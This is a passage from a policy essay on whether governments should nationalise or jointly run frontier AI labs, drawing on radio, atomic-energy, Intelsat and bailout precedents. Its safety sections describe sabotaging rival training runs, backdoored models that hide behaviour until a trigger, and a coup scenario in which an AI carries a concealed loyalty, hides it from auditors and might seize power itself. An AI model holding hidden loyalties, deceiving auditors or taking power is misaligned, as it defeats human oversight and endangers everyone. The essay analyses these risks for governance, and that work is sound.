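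The first year shows that the department can organise AI research on a large scale. It selected 297 projects, according to its announcement *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) reports that in October the department announced $159 million for a second round of project awards and $96 million for early-career researchers. Dille's *Energy eyes expanded use of AI agents to accelerate scientific research* (2026) reports that it is also deploying AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, across its national laboratories.

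But the Genesis Mission depends heavily on the companies that a takeover would affect. In October, 11 firms committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits, including $1 billion from Nvidia, $500 million from AMD and $200 million from OpenAI. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, adds that large teams needed a private partner to apply for a $293 million funding round, and that companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and nonprofits in the first 278 awards. That round equals about 0.05% of the $567 billion that Anthropic may spend on computing power.

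Even at this size, the mission's funding has caused friction. Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads it, has had to deny reports that his office is diverting funds from other research. A nationalised frontier lab would need far more money and would have to ask Congress for it every year.

Genesis is a fair test of whether the government can use advanced AI, and so far the government seems to be doing that reasonably well. It is a weaker test of whether the government could build a frontier model, because it mainly applies AI to science. An obvious next trial would be for a national laboratory to train a general model under a contractor allowed to pay market salaries, and to measure how far that model lagged behind the companies' models.

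## What earlier takeovers and shared programmes show

Governments have taken control of important technologies before, and have sometimes shared them with allies. The closest cases are American radio in the First World War, atomic energy in the Second, the satellite organisation Intelsat, and the rescues of Conrail and General Motors. They differ in how the state got the technology, what allies received and how the arrangement ended.

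### Radio in the First World War

The largest radio operator in the United States before the First World War was American Marconi, a subsidiary of a British company. A 1912 law let the president close or take over radio stations in wartime, with compensation, so President Wilson had the statutory authority that Truman lacked in the steel case. He used it on 6 April 1917, the day the country entered the war. *Executive Order No. 2585* (1917) gave the navy any station it needed, "to the exclusion of any other control or use", and allowed it to close the rest. The navy took over 59 commercial stations.

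Josephus Daniels, the navy secretary, wanted permanent public control of radio. He argued in *Secretary of the Navy Josephus Daniels to President Woodrow Wilson* (1917) that radio was a "natural Government monopoly" because stations interfere with each other's signals. He also feared powerful stations under foreign influence. During the war the navy began buying stations as well as running them. It paid $1.6 million for the Federal Telegraph Company's stations and patents, then bought most of American Marconi's shore stations. The New York Herald (1918) reported that these purchases raised the number of naval stations from 58 to 111.

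Patents were a harder problem, because rival companies held patents on different parts of the same equipment. Good receivers needed the three-element vacuum tube, which neither Marconi nor its competitor De Forest could legally make without the other's consent. The navy told manufacturers to go ahead and accepted responsibility for some of the patent claims. In July 1918 Congress passed a law, later section 1498, confirming that patent owners should sue the government for this kind of use.

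Howeth (1963), in *The Navy and the Patent Situation*, reports that seven firms claimed a total of $14.86 million in compensation and 17 others claimed unspecified amounts. A government board examined 1,400 contracts and recommended awards of just under $2.9 million, about 7% of what the government had spent on the equipment. Marconi first listed 350 patents, then reduced the list to four. Congress left the matter to the Court of Claims, where the government eventually settled most of the claims.

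Daniels asked Congress for a permanent government radio monopoly in December 1918. One congressman accused him of buying the commercial systems "without the consent of Congress" after a committee had refused to approve the idea, as Howeth recounts in *Attempts to Establish a United States Government Radio Monopoly* (1963). The Republicans, who favoured private industry, had just won both chambers, and the committee unanimously shelved the bill in January 1919. Wilson agreed to return the remaining stations to their owners on 1 March 1920.

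Although Britain had been an ally in the war, the navy next set out to remove British influence from American radio. General Electric was negotiating to supply British Marconi with 24 Alexanderson alternators, the best long-distance transmitters of the time, for about $3 million. In April 1919 naval officers persuaded General Electric's directors to stop by appealing to their patriotism. General Electric then bought the British stake in American Marconi. The British owners sold partly because they expected Congress to restrict foreign control. The result was a new private company, the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). Foreigners could vote no more than 20% of its stock, its directors had to be American citizens, and a naval officer attended board meetings.

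The government therefore gave up the stations and still got the result it cared about most, but it had much less influence over how RCA behaved. The navy had expected the company to license its patents freely, but RCA refused to sell vacuum tubes to competing radio operators. *The Navy and the Radio Corporation of America* (Howeth, 1963) reports that by December 1920 Stanford Hooper, an officer who had helped create RCA, was complaining about its attempts at monopoly. Daniels had never approved the draft charter that would have defined the company's relationship with the government.

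This is a warning for Aschenbrenner's plan, in which the labs return to civilian business after a government project. The conditions would have to be in writing before the companies were released. Wartime protection from patent claims had also let manufacturers combine everybody's inventions, and when it ended, no company could safely sell a complete modern radio. A public project that combined the secret methods of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would similarly have to decide who could use the combined methods afterwards.

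### Atomic energy

#### How the government came to own it

The American government paid for most of the work on the atomic bomb, organised from 1942 as the Manhattan Project, and its contracts dealt with rights to inventions in advance, so it did not have to take the bomb from a company. Picker (2014) describes two versions of these contract terms. Under the stricter one, the government could decide whether to patent an invention and who would control the rights. Under the other, the contractor could apply for patents but had to give the government a free licence for military use.

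US officials tried to acquire the patents for the whole field of atomic energy. By January 1947 they had recorded more than 5,600 inventions and filed some 2,100 secret applications, according to Wellerstein's *The Secret Patents for the Atomic Bomb*. The physicist Leo Szilard hoped to use his rights in the first nuclear reactors to influence how the Manhattan Project was run. General Leslie Groves, its head, told him to sign over the rights or leave, and he signed.

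Ownership was harder to settle for work that scientists had done before they had a government contract. Glenn Seaborg's team had made its main discoveries about plutonium at the University of California, which thought it might own them too. The dispute lasted about ten years and ended with a payment of $100,000 to each inventor, roughly $1.2 million in today's money. Wellerstein's *Patenting the bomb* (2008) describes the patent programme as an improvised attempt at control when no law on atomic energy existed.

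Congress passed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* in August of that year. The Act made a new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country, and of every plant that could make enough for a bomb. It revoked, with compensation, patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissionable material, and banned new patents of that kind. For civilian inventions, it created a compulsory licence that paid the owner a reasonable royalty. An owner who rejected the Commission's valuation of property it had taken got half that amount immediately and could sue for more.

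A law on custody of AI models could borrow two other parts of the Act. Anyone who invented something useful for making fissionable material or atomic weapons had to send the Commission a complete description, usually within 60 days, unless they applied for a patent. This duty covered unpublished methods, which section 1498 does not. The Act's secrecy rules applied to "all data" about making atomic weapons, including data that a private person had produced with private money, which ordinary classification doesn't cover. If Congress passed similar rules for frontier models, the labs would presumably demand compensation for their trade secrets under *Monsanto*.

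#### What Britain received

In 1941 Britain was ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research, and a British scientific committee concluded that a bomb was feasible. Roosevelt suggested a joint project that October, but Churchill did not reply until December and the two programmes stayed separate. Britain missed its best chance to negotiate, because when it later wanted to combine the programmes, the Americans were spending far more and had begun to restrict what they shared.

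The U.S. and U.K. governments' *Quebec Agreement* (1943) restored cooperation. Each country promised not to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or passing on information. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would supervise the work. Scientists working in the same area would exchange information fully, but sharing information about the design and operation of large plants would require special arrangements. Churchill also gave up any commercial benefits beyond what the president considered fair.

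British scientists then joined the Manhattan Project, and in July 1945 the British government consented to the use of the bomb against Japan. It thought it also had a promise for the post-war period, because Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed at Hyde Park in September 1944 that "full collaboration" for military and commercial purposes should continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries decided to end it. But when Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy of this agreement and had to ask the British for one.

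In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed another promise, this time of "full and effective cooperation". Clement Attlee, who had replaced Churchill, thought it entitled Britain to American help building its own plutonium reactors. Truman replied that it covered only basic science, and that nobody had told him otherwise when he signed. According to Arneson's State Department memorandum, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, American officials did not want to help build such reactors in a country so exposed to attack. They also thought they would have to register a new agreement with the United Nations, which could disrupt talks there on international control.

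The 1946 Act then cut Britain off. It banned exchanging information about industrial uses of atomic energy with any foreign country until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Its secrecy rules covered weapons, and it prohibited the Commission from giving fissionable material to foreign governments. Most members of Congress didn't know about the Quebec Agreement when they voted. The Act's sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon, reportedly told Churchill later that he would not have pushed the Act through if he had seen the agreement. Britain published the agreement in 1954, as the command paper listed in the UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943).

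Britain still had some bargaining power because of uranium. Under a temporary deal in July 1946, Britain and the United States split new supplies equally. The British stockpile soon far exceeded the country's needs, while the American programme was running short, so Washington returned to negotiations in late 1947. Under the January 1948 arrangement, the United States got most of the ore, and Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas. Britain also gave up the Quebec Agreement, including its right to be asked before the United States used the bomb. According to Arneson, the Americans then shared less within those nine areas than the British wanted.

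The cut-off slowed the British programme but did not stop it. Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952. William Penney, who led the work, had been at Los Alamos, so Britain kept the tacit knowledge he had gained there despite the Act. Klaus Fuchs also kept what he had learned. He had gained access to Los Alamos as a member of the British team, and he passed its secrets to the Soviet Union. His arrest in 1950 damaged talks about closer cooperation.

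#### The restored partnership of 1958

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, which alarmed the US government. Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb design a month later. In 1958 Congress changed the law so that the United States could share weapon designs with an ally that had made "substantial progress" on its own. Only Britain qualified. The two governments signed the Mutual Defence Agreement on 3 July 1958, and it is still in force.

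The state also loosened its monopoly at home. Private companies could own nuclear reactors under licence from 1954, and the fuel from 1964. Only weapons stayed entirely with the state. Aschenbrenner expects roughly the same division between civilian and military work for superintelligence.

### Intelsat

In 1960 AT&T, which dominated the American telephone business, told regulators that it planned a network of communications satellites. The government feared a monopoly that would serve mainly rich countries, and wanted a global system that would win friends in the Cold War. As Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts, officials considered public ownership but settled on a private company with a public purpose. Congress created COMSAT in 1962. Telecommunications carriers got half its shares and the public got the other half. The president appointed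 three of its 15 directors.

The government didn't have to seize anything to keep AT&T from controlling the satellite system, because it had paid for much of the early research and controlled the rockets. COMSAT raised $200 million from investors and hired other companies to build the satellites. A frontier lab doesn't depend on the government as AT&T did, so a new public-private company would have to compete with the existing labs or hire them.

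The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in August 1964. They reached an agreement in two years by keeping the group small and postponing the permanent terms. Each member's vote and investment depended on its expected use of the system, which officials estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with just over 60% of the votes and could not fall below 50.5%, however many countries joined.

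Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus at least 12.5% from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia had 8.5% between them, so some European votes were necessary. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for budgets, contracts, launches and a few other matters. The Europeans could therefore delay these decisions but not block them permanently. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

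MacAskill's AGI project borrows Intelsat's weighted voting, but the United States might reach his two-thirds threshold alone. Intelsat's rule would prevent this because it always required additional votes from other members.

Members also got free access to inventions and technical data from work that Intelsat paid for, but its contractors did not have to reveal everything else they knew. Under the permanent terms, members could use the inventions without charge in Intelsat's own system but had to agree on fair payment for other uses. American export controls kept Intelsat from getting some technical information about military satellites. An allied AI project would have this problem more often, because much the same model could write software for a bank and find weaknesses in an enemy's network.

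Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. The permanent terms, which took effect in 1973, moved power towards the other members by limiting the United States to 40% of the votes, ending COMSAT's management of the system by 1979 and making it easier to set up regional networks.

The United States accepted this because it cared most about the early decisions and expected its technical lead to shrink. It might bargain the same way over AI. But if it expects the first country with superintelligence to keep its lead permanently, it would give up far more by promising to share power later, and allies would have less reason to believe the promise.

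France and West Germany were founding members of Intelsat, but they also built their own Symphonie satellites. When they asked the United States to launch them in the early 1970s, Washington insisted that the satellites not compete commercially with Intelsat. This condition helped persuade European governments to develop their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979. American restrictions had similarly encouraged Britain to build its own atomic bomb.

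Intelsat eventually had more than 140 members. By the 1990s it was losing telephone traffic to undersea fibre-optic cables, other satellite companies were offering lower prices, and the end of the Cold War had removed much of the original American motive for it. The members turned it into a private company in 2001 and received shares they could sell. Britain, by contrast, had come out of the wartime atomic partnership mostly with what its scientists remembered.

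### Conrail and General Motors

Schneier and Nathan Sanders would have the government take over OpenAI and Anthropic only if the companies failed. American governments have taken over large failed companies before, though neither of the main examples was a research laboratory.

| | Conrail | General Motors |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | Penn Central and other north-eastern railways | The carmaker, bankrupt in June 2009 |
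| Federal spending | About $7 billion | $49.5 billion |
| Largest federal stake | 85% | 61% |
| Foreign partners | None | Canada and Ontario, with about 12% |
| Federal exit | Share sale in 1987 | Last shares sold in December 2013 |
| Money recovered | About $1.9 billion | About $39 billion |

Conrail took over the railways' track and trains in April 1976, before anyone had agreed on a price. As with Nixon's tapes, the owners argued about payment afterwards, and Penn Central's estate eventually accepted about $2.1 billion. Public money kept the trains running, but public ownership alone did not make Conrail profitable. It kept losing money until the early 1980s, when it cut its workforce and benefited from a 1980 law that let railways set more of their own prices and abandon unprofitable routes.

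The General Motors rescue was much faster. The government forced out the chief executive in March 2009, and a new company with the best factories and brands left bankruptcy in July, 40 days after the filing. That is fast enough to be useful even for an AI lab. Officials said they would vote on major matters such as the choice of directors but stay out of daily management.

Canada's part in GM's rescue is a rare example of allies owning a company together. The Canadian and Ontario governments contributed money and received shares, the right to nominate a director, and a promise that GM would keep a minimum proportion of its production in Canada. They did not need a treaty, which supports Bostrom's claim that ordinary company law is a quick way to include other countries. But the shares gave Canada no right to GM's designs.

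Both companies had track or factories that would remain if some of the staff left. An insolvent lab would have much less of lasting value. Canada and the United States could also wait for car sales to recover, but a lab that stopped training for a year would probably lose its place at the frontier.

### How well the nuclear analogy fits AI

Supporters of a government project usually compare it to the Manhattan Project, because both involve secret research that could decide a war. The two are alike in some other ways. Both rely heavily on a fairly small number of experts, many of them from allied countries, and in both the leading state fears that a rival will steal the results. But the 1946 monopoly depended on conditions that are mostly absent in AI.

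| | Radio, 1917 | Atomic energy, 1946 | Satellites, 1964 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who paid for development | Mostly companies | Mostly governments | Governments and companies | Mostly companies |
| Main customers | Shipping, business, the navy | The military | Telephone companies, broadcasters | Businesses and the public |
| What a state could control | Stations and frequencies | Fissionable material | Rockets | Advanced chips and large data centres |
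| Foreign interests | British ownership | British and Canadian science, Congolese uranium | Ground stations | Staff, investors, chip-making equipment |

A country with a blueprint for a nuclear bomb still has to produce plutonium or enriched uranium to build one, so the Atomic Energy Commission could control weapons by controlling those materials. Model weights are easy to copy, which leaves advanced chips as the nearest equivalent in AI. But companies sell these chips for many ordinary uses, and smugglers have evaded the controls on them. Even uranium turned out to be less scarce than American officials had hoped when they tried to buy up the world's supply.

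The armed forces were the only lawful buyer of atomic bombs, so secrecy didn't cost the producers any other sales. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for research partly with revenue from businesses and the public. A government that reserved their best models for itself would have to replace that money. Like AI, radio and satellites had large civilian markets, and both ended up in private hands.

The US government had created the atomic energy industry. In 1946 most of the important plants, contracts and patents already belonged to the government, so compensating the remaining inventors was fairly cheap. A comparable takeover of OpenAI and Anthropic would cost about $3.4 trillion at current values. It would also disrupt two working companies, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission inherited an organisation that the army had built.

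These differences weaken the precedent for a takeover more than the precedent for secrecy or sharing. Congress could still impose strict rules on who sees a lab's methods, and the British experience would still matter to an ally that contributed researchers. Radio is a better precedent for the takeover. Private companies had developed it, foreigners had invested in it, and several rivals held knowledge that worked best when combined. The radio takeover relied on a declared war and a law that Congress had passed five years earlier, and Congress still refused to make the monopoly permanent after the war.

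### Two readings of the 1946 cut-off

One reading is that promises to allies do not last. Britain had supplied early research, sent scientists and given up commercial claims, and two presidents had given it several assurances. Britain still lost most of its access within a year of the war's end, when American interests changed. A treaty might not have helped, because Congress can override one with a later law. On this view, an ally that closes its own AI programme to join an American project would repeat Britain's mistake.

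The other reading is that Britain had the wrong kind of promise. The Quebec Agreement was a secret deal between two leaders, and Congress had no chance to approve it. A treaty could have made a difference, because section 8 of the 1946 Act gave any later treaty approved by the Senate, or agreement approved by Congress, priority over the Act wherever they conflicted. The 1958 agreement had the support of Congress and has lasted 68 years. Intelsat, which also rested on a public agreement and an act of Congress, kept its promise to renegotiate even though this reduced American power.

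The second reading explains why Britain was so easy to cut off, but the first better explains when cooperation returned. Congress changed the law after Britain had built its own weapons, and it limited the change to countries that had done so. Britain's uranium had likewise reopened negotiations in 1947, after appeals to earlier promises had failed. It is hard to know whether a ratified treaty would have survived in 1946 if Britain had had neither bombs nor uranium.

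An ally considering an AI project would be safest if it got approval from Congress and also kept something the United States continues to need. The Netherlands could do this more easily with its chip-making machines than Britain could with its researchers, who can move to California. An AI treaty would also have to specify whether members get research papers, use of a model over the internet, its weights, or the methods for training the next one. Truman and Attlee signed the same promise of "full and effective cooperation" but disagreed about whether it included the plans for a reactor.

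## Whether one government-controlled project would be safer

A single government project to build AGI could end a dangerous race between companies and protect the results better than the companies do. It could also go wrong in the ways the Manhattan Project did, which began as a race against a German bomb that was never close to completion and kept its secrets from Germany but not from the Soviet Union. The project's effects on racing, theft, accidents and the abuse of power need to be assessed separately, because a measure that reduces one of these dangers often increases another.

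Nobody has tested both arrangements for frontier AI research, so the evidence consists of arguments and analogies. The fullest comparison is Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar. They find it very unclear whether merging the Western labs would be good or bad, but their best guess is that it would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power.

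### Racing

A company with competitors has a reason to release a model before finishing its tests. A single project would remove most of this pressure within the West. If it combined all the West's chips, it might also get further ahead of China. Davidson and Hadshar point out that this could make the race less intense, because a country with a long lead can stop for a few months without falling behind when its models become dangerous.

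Competition also improves safety in some ways. Labs look for faults in each other's models, and publish safety research partly to seem more responsible than their rivals. Regulators could also slow several companies down without merging them. A single project would therefore be a much smaller improvement over a few well-regulated labs than over unregulated ones.

Rival states are a bigger problem. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that an American crash programme would invite sabotage. If the United States built superintelligence, it could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, including China, or keep control and dominate China. China would therefore try to stop the project before it succeeded.

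They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state would probably start by spying. It might then get an insider to tamper with the training data, or have hackers quietly spoil a training run. If that failed, it could attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort bomb the building. A compound in the American desert would be easy to see by satellite, and many of its best researchers would be Chinese citizens. Burying the data centre could take three to five times as long as building it above ground, and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. That sum looks less prohibitive beside Anthropic's spending plans, but the delay would still matter.

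The historical evidence for the argument is mixed. The United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s but held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iranian centrifuges, but Iran kept enriching uranium.

Much of the argument also applies to private labs. A private lab on the verge of superintelligence would threaten China just as much as a government project would, and Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe the large companies' efforts as "AI Manhattan Projects" already under way. Government ownership would add a declared national purpose. Davidson and Hadshar think China might respond by merging its own labs, trying harder to steal the weights, or blockading Taiwan. Once American leaders had announced a race, they would also find it politically harder to stop at a dangerous moment, however large their lead.

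Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, question whether threats of sabotage would keep the situation stable. The United States and China would each need to see into the other's project and be able to damage it, while both kept terrorists out. Excellent security would make this arrangement less stable, because China could no longer tell how close the American project was to success.

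### Theft

When several labs have similar models, a thief only needs to steal from the one with the weakest defences. A single project would leave only one organisation to protect, and the intelligence agencies would give it their full help. When Belfield wrote in 2024, none of the companies had reached the third of the RAND Corporation's five security levels, at which a lab can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Protection against the most capable states would require the fifth.

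Government security isn't always good either. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had taken personal data on 21.5 million people from its background-check records. A year later, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools obtained from the National Security Agency. Aschenbrenner's case for moving the labs' work to secure sites therefore needs evidence that this project would do better.

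The project would also be a more valuable target, because a successful thief could get all of the West's models and methods rather than one lab's. Davidson and Hadshar expect more serious and earlier attacks, perhaps before the project had finished building its defences. If the project employed more people in more buildings than the labs it replaced, it would have more staff who could be bribed and more buildings to guard. An allied project would add further sites and staff from several governments.

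Davidson and Hadshar conclude that merging the labs would probably make the weights harder to steal but give China a stronger motive to try. A merger would therefore protect better against criminals and minor states than against China, the thief Aschenbrenner worries about most. Much of the improvement might not require a merger, since the government could provide strong security to several labs or make it a condition of operating. Davidson and Hadshar admit that they aren't security experts, and an expert could overturn this part of their case more easily than the rest.

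### Accidents

The accident that people fear most is that researchers lose control of a model whose goals differ from theirs. A simple calculation favours having fewer projects. If each of n projects has a chance p of causing a catastrophe, and their mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If four projects each carry an independent 5% risk, the chance that at least one goes wrong is about 19%. A single project would have to be nearly four times as dangerous as each separate lab to carry the same overall risk. But the labs' mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because the labs train their models in similar ways. If they all had the same blind spot, the number of projects would make little difference, and a merged project would have no competitor to notice the problem.

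Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) interviewed experts for *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* about what a government project would need to be safe, but she takes no position on whether there should be one. One key advantage, in her view, is that the project could set a single list of dangerous abilities that would halt development. A company that stops alone may lose its place to a less careful one. Anthropic's safety policy at the time let the company relax its safeguards if such a competitor was overtaking it.

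Her project would have to pass a checkpoint before the main training run, after it, before staff used the model internally, and whenever the model was to get access to more systems or data. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that going ahead was safe enough. A civilian board of technical experts would then decide by a supermajority. Congress would have to create this board by law so that the project's managers could not overrule it.

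Between checkpoints, any member of the technical staff could stop a training run, much as a worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to stop production. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. The employee on duty to carry out requests to stop training would have no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. Another team, independent of the people building AGI, would track China's progress, because the builders might exaggerate it to justify going faster.

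AI that does its own research would need a speed limit. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests that if such AI made development 30 times faster, people might have to spend 30 times as many hours checking the work.

She concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a convincing safety case for models much more powerful than those of 2025. A project that followed her rules would probably have to pause, perhaps for a long time. Such a pause is hard to reconcile with the congressional commission's call for a race to AGI, or with Aschenbrenner's timetable. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would tolerate a risk above 10%. Having a single set of rules is an advantage only if the government is willing to follow them when China seems close behind.

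#### Secrecy and outside review

A classified project would also make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes. Anthropic at least let METR study its internal data and publish an estimate. A government project would have stronger legal grounds to refuse such a review, and might already have hired most of the people who could do one.

Nuclear weapons work is a discouraging precedent. In December 1949, the US government deliberately released radioactive iodine into the air from its plutonium plant at Hanford, Washington, in a secret experiment that the public learned of only in 1986. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress separated the two jobs in a 1974 law.

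Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a special inspector general with expert staff and the power to demand documents. She would also let employees challenge a decision anonymously through a representative. The Pentagon's inspector general already reports to Congress twice a year, and the public gets the reports within 60 days, without the parts that would endanger national security. These measures would help, but outsiders who read a redacted report would know only that somebody had checked the work, and couldn't check it themselves.

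### Abuse of power

Aschenbrenner trusts laws, courts and habits of obedience to keep the military in check. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that these checks would last. Even dictators need the cooperation of soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse it. AI that could replace these people would remove that need.

In a government project, a coup might happen like this:

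1. The government puts the best models and most of the chips under one authority. For security reasons, only a few officials can use the most dangerous abilities.
2. AI takes over most of the research, so the project no longer needs many of the employees who might object or alert the press.
3. The project's director has the AI trained to obey the director personally. That AI then builds the next generation with the same loyalty, but hides it.
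4. The armed forces buy drones and robots that run on the project's models, because no other supplier is nearly as good.
5. The director orders the machines to seize the capital.

A president could gain the means for a coup more directly by insisting that military AI obey the commander-in-chief even when the law is unclear. An official with sole access to the best hacking tools might not need loyal machines, because they could take over or disable those of the armed forces. The whole army would not have to consist of robots, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out.

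The scenario requires AI that is better than top human experts at tasks such as weapons design and cyberattack, and most versions also require armies to give machines a great deal of independence. Researchers have already trained models to hide a harmful behaviour until a certain signal appears, but in 2025 Forethought considered such deception basic and easy to detect. Plotters would also have to trust their AI completely, because an AI with its own goals might help them seize power and then keep it for itself.

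A company's chief executive could attempt much the same thing, and Forethought thinks leaders of AI projects are the people most likely to plant secret loyalties. But a government can monitor a company and send in the police, and Forethought's note on world government points out that nobody has the same power over a government project. The note still favours public control if the first AGI project is likely to end up ruling the world, because democracies have at least some experience of restraining political power.

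Having only one project makes a plot harder to detect. No outside auditor would understand the project's methods as well as its own staff do, and an AI that helped with an internal audit might share a hidden loyalty with the models it was checking. When several labs are roughly equal, each lab's models can check the others', and the armed forces can avoid depending on one supplier. Competing labs also have to sell good models to the public to stay in business, so people outside the labs have capable AI too.

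Forethought proposes three kinds of safeguards. The first are rules for the AI itself, which should obey the law, refuse to plant hidden loyalties and serve no party's interests. The second are technical safeguards, under which different teams would control different stages of development, several people would review all the code, and outside auditors would see the training data. The third would spread power among people, so that no one person commands enough machines for a coup, and legislators, courts and preferably allied governments oversee the project.

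Buying military AI from several independent projects is an important safeguard, and it is impossible if there is only one project. Forethought therefore advises governments not to centralise unless they must to reduce other risks, and to prefer a public-private partnership to nationalisation if they do. Limiting a dangerous model to fewer people makes it harder to steal but easier for those people to abuse. As a compromise, Forethought proposes giving several vetted bodies access to such models without releasing them to the public.

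#### Whether foreign members could block a coup

The voting rules in the main text of MacAskill's plan would let any four founding members block a change to the values that the project trains into its AI. This would stop a president who openly asked for an AI loyal to the White House, but it wouldn't stop someone from secretly training a loyalty into the AI, because that change would never be put to a vote.

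Splitting the key to the weights would also do little, since the plotters would use models that were already running. The kill switches might help more, because an allied leader who learned of the plot in time could shut down the data centres and deprive the plotters of their AI advisers and hackers. But drones with onboard computers would keep working. Allies could also cut off the supply of chips, though this would take months to have much effect and a coup might be over in days.

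An ally with a working copy of the model, as some members of Belfield's partnership might have, could examine it with its own experts. But if someone had trained a hidden loyalty into the original, the ally's copy would have it too. Each member could also keep a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code calculated from the file that changes if anyone alters the weights. Comparing fingerprints would reveal tampering after training, but not a loyalty introduced during training. To look for a hidden loyalty, foreign inspectors would need the training data, the code and the records of who changed what.

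Allies would protect the project best by having skilled staff inside it, with full access and a secure way to warn their own governments. Plotters would then have to deceive or remove these people as well. Giving allies votes or custody of a stored model file would add much less protection. The Quebec Agreement likewise gave Britain no say over what an American government did at home.

### The facts that would settle it

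Davidson and Hadshar list ways their guess against a single project could be wrong. Most depend on questions of fact that nobody can answer yet.

| Unknown | Favours one project | Favours several |
|---|---|---|
| China's response | It lacks the chips to speed up much | It merges its labs and steps up theft or sabotage |
| Security | The government can properly protect only one project | It can protect several |
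| Regulation | Rules fail to stop Western labs from cutting corners | Rules work, and labs compete on safety |
| Checks on a single project | They hold even after it becomes very powerful | Its leaders can ignore them |
| The larger danger | Loss of control, or dangerous AI in many hands | Dictatorship |

China's shortage of chips is some evidence for the left-hand column. The confused restriction of Claude Fable 5 in 2026 suggests that the US government isn't yet good at regulating several labs, but it would also have to run the single project. Davidson and Hadshar note that a government that would do one of these jobs well would probably do the other well too.

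The last row of the table depends on judgement as well as fact. Davidson and Hadshar put the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field estimate, so the risk of dictatorship can weigh more heavily in their conclusion. Davidson also worked on the coup report, so the two works do not support the same view independently.

Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think the present course will probably lead to human extinction. They rate the risk of losing control as high under both a US national project and lightly regulated companies. They expect the national project to be better at keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, but more likely to lead to war or lasting authoritarian rule. They would prefer governments to build the means to halt frontier development worldwide, and then use them. Belfield, unlike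 them, ranks a national project above private companies on safety from accidents.

Davidson and Hadshar think that how well the arrangement is designed matters more than whether there is one project or several. A central project could be limited to the first stage of training and safety tests, and required to share models close to its best with several companies that would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, the labs could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a much more capable model. This would keep competitors who could check each other's work, and would not require the government to own any of them.

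## Whether allies would join and the leading state would share

An allied project can work only if other governments think membership is worth what they would have to give up, and if the United States, which already has the best models, prefers sharing them to selling access.

### The membership calculation

A state should join if

p × V > C + B

V is the value of access to the project's models, and p is the chance that the leading state keeps its promise to provide it. C is what the member contributes in money, chips, electricity or staff. B is what the member gives up by not building its own model. V should include only what membership adds to the access any customer can buy, such as better models, a vote or a copy of the weights.

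Suppose, with invented numbers, that access is worth $100 billion to a country over ten years. Membership costs it $65 billion, made up of a $40 billion contribution and the $25 billion its own programme would have been worth. If the country is 90% sure of getting access, it can expect $90 billion from membership and should join. If its trust falls to 50%, it can expect only $50 billion and should stay out, even though the models are as good as before. The break-even point is 65%.

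A country with no realistic programme of its own has a B of about zero and would join at any level of trust above 40%. France, which has Mistral, would need a higher level.

Better terms can make up for some of the missing trust. Suppose the country pays half its contribution at the start and the other half only if it gets access, and keeps a copy of an older model worth $20 billion if Washington cuts it off. At 50% trust, it now expects $60 billion of value for $55 billion of cost, so it should join. Neither concession would be enough alone. Allies therefore have reason to care about custody and payment schedules at least as much as about votes.

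The formula treats access as all or nothing, but a cut-off in the eighth year would do much less harm than one in the first.

### How allies reacted to the June cut-off

The events of June 2026 gave governments some evidence about p. On 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, according to RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026) reports that about 200 institutions in 15 countries had by then used an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to look for security flaws. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the extension of export controls to AI models unprecedented. The department authorised release to specific "trusted partners", according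 to the same article, so allies' access then depended on which partners Washington chose.

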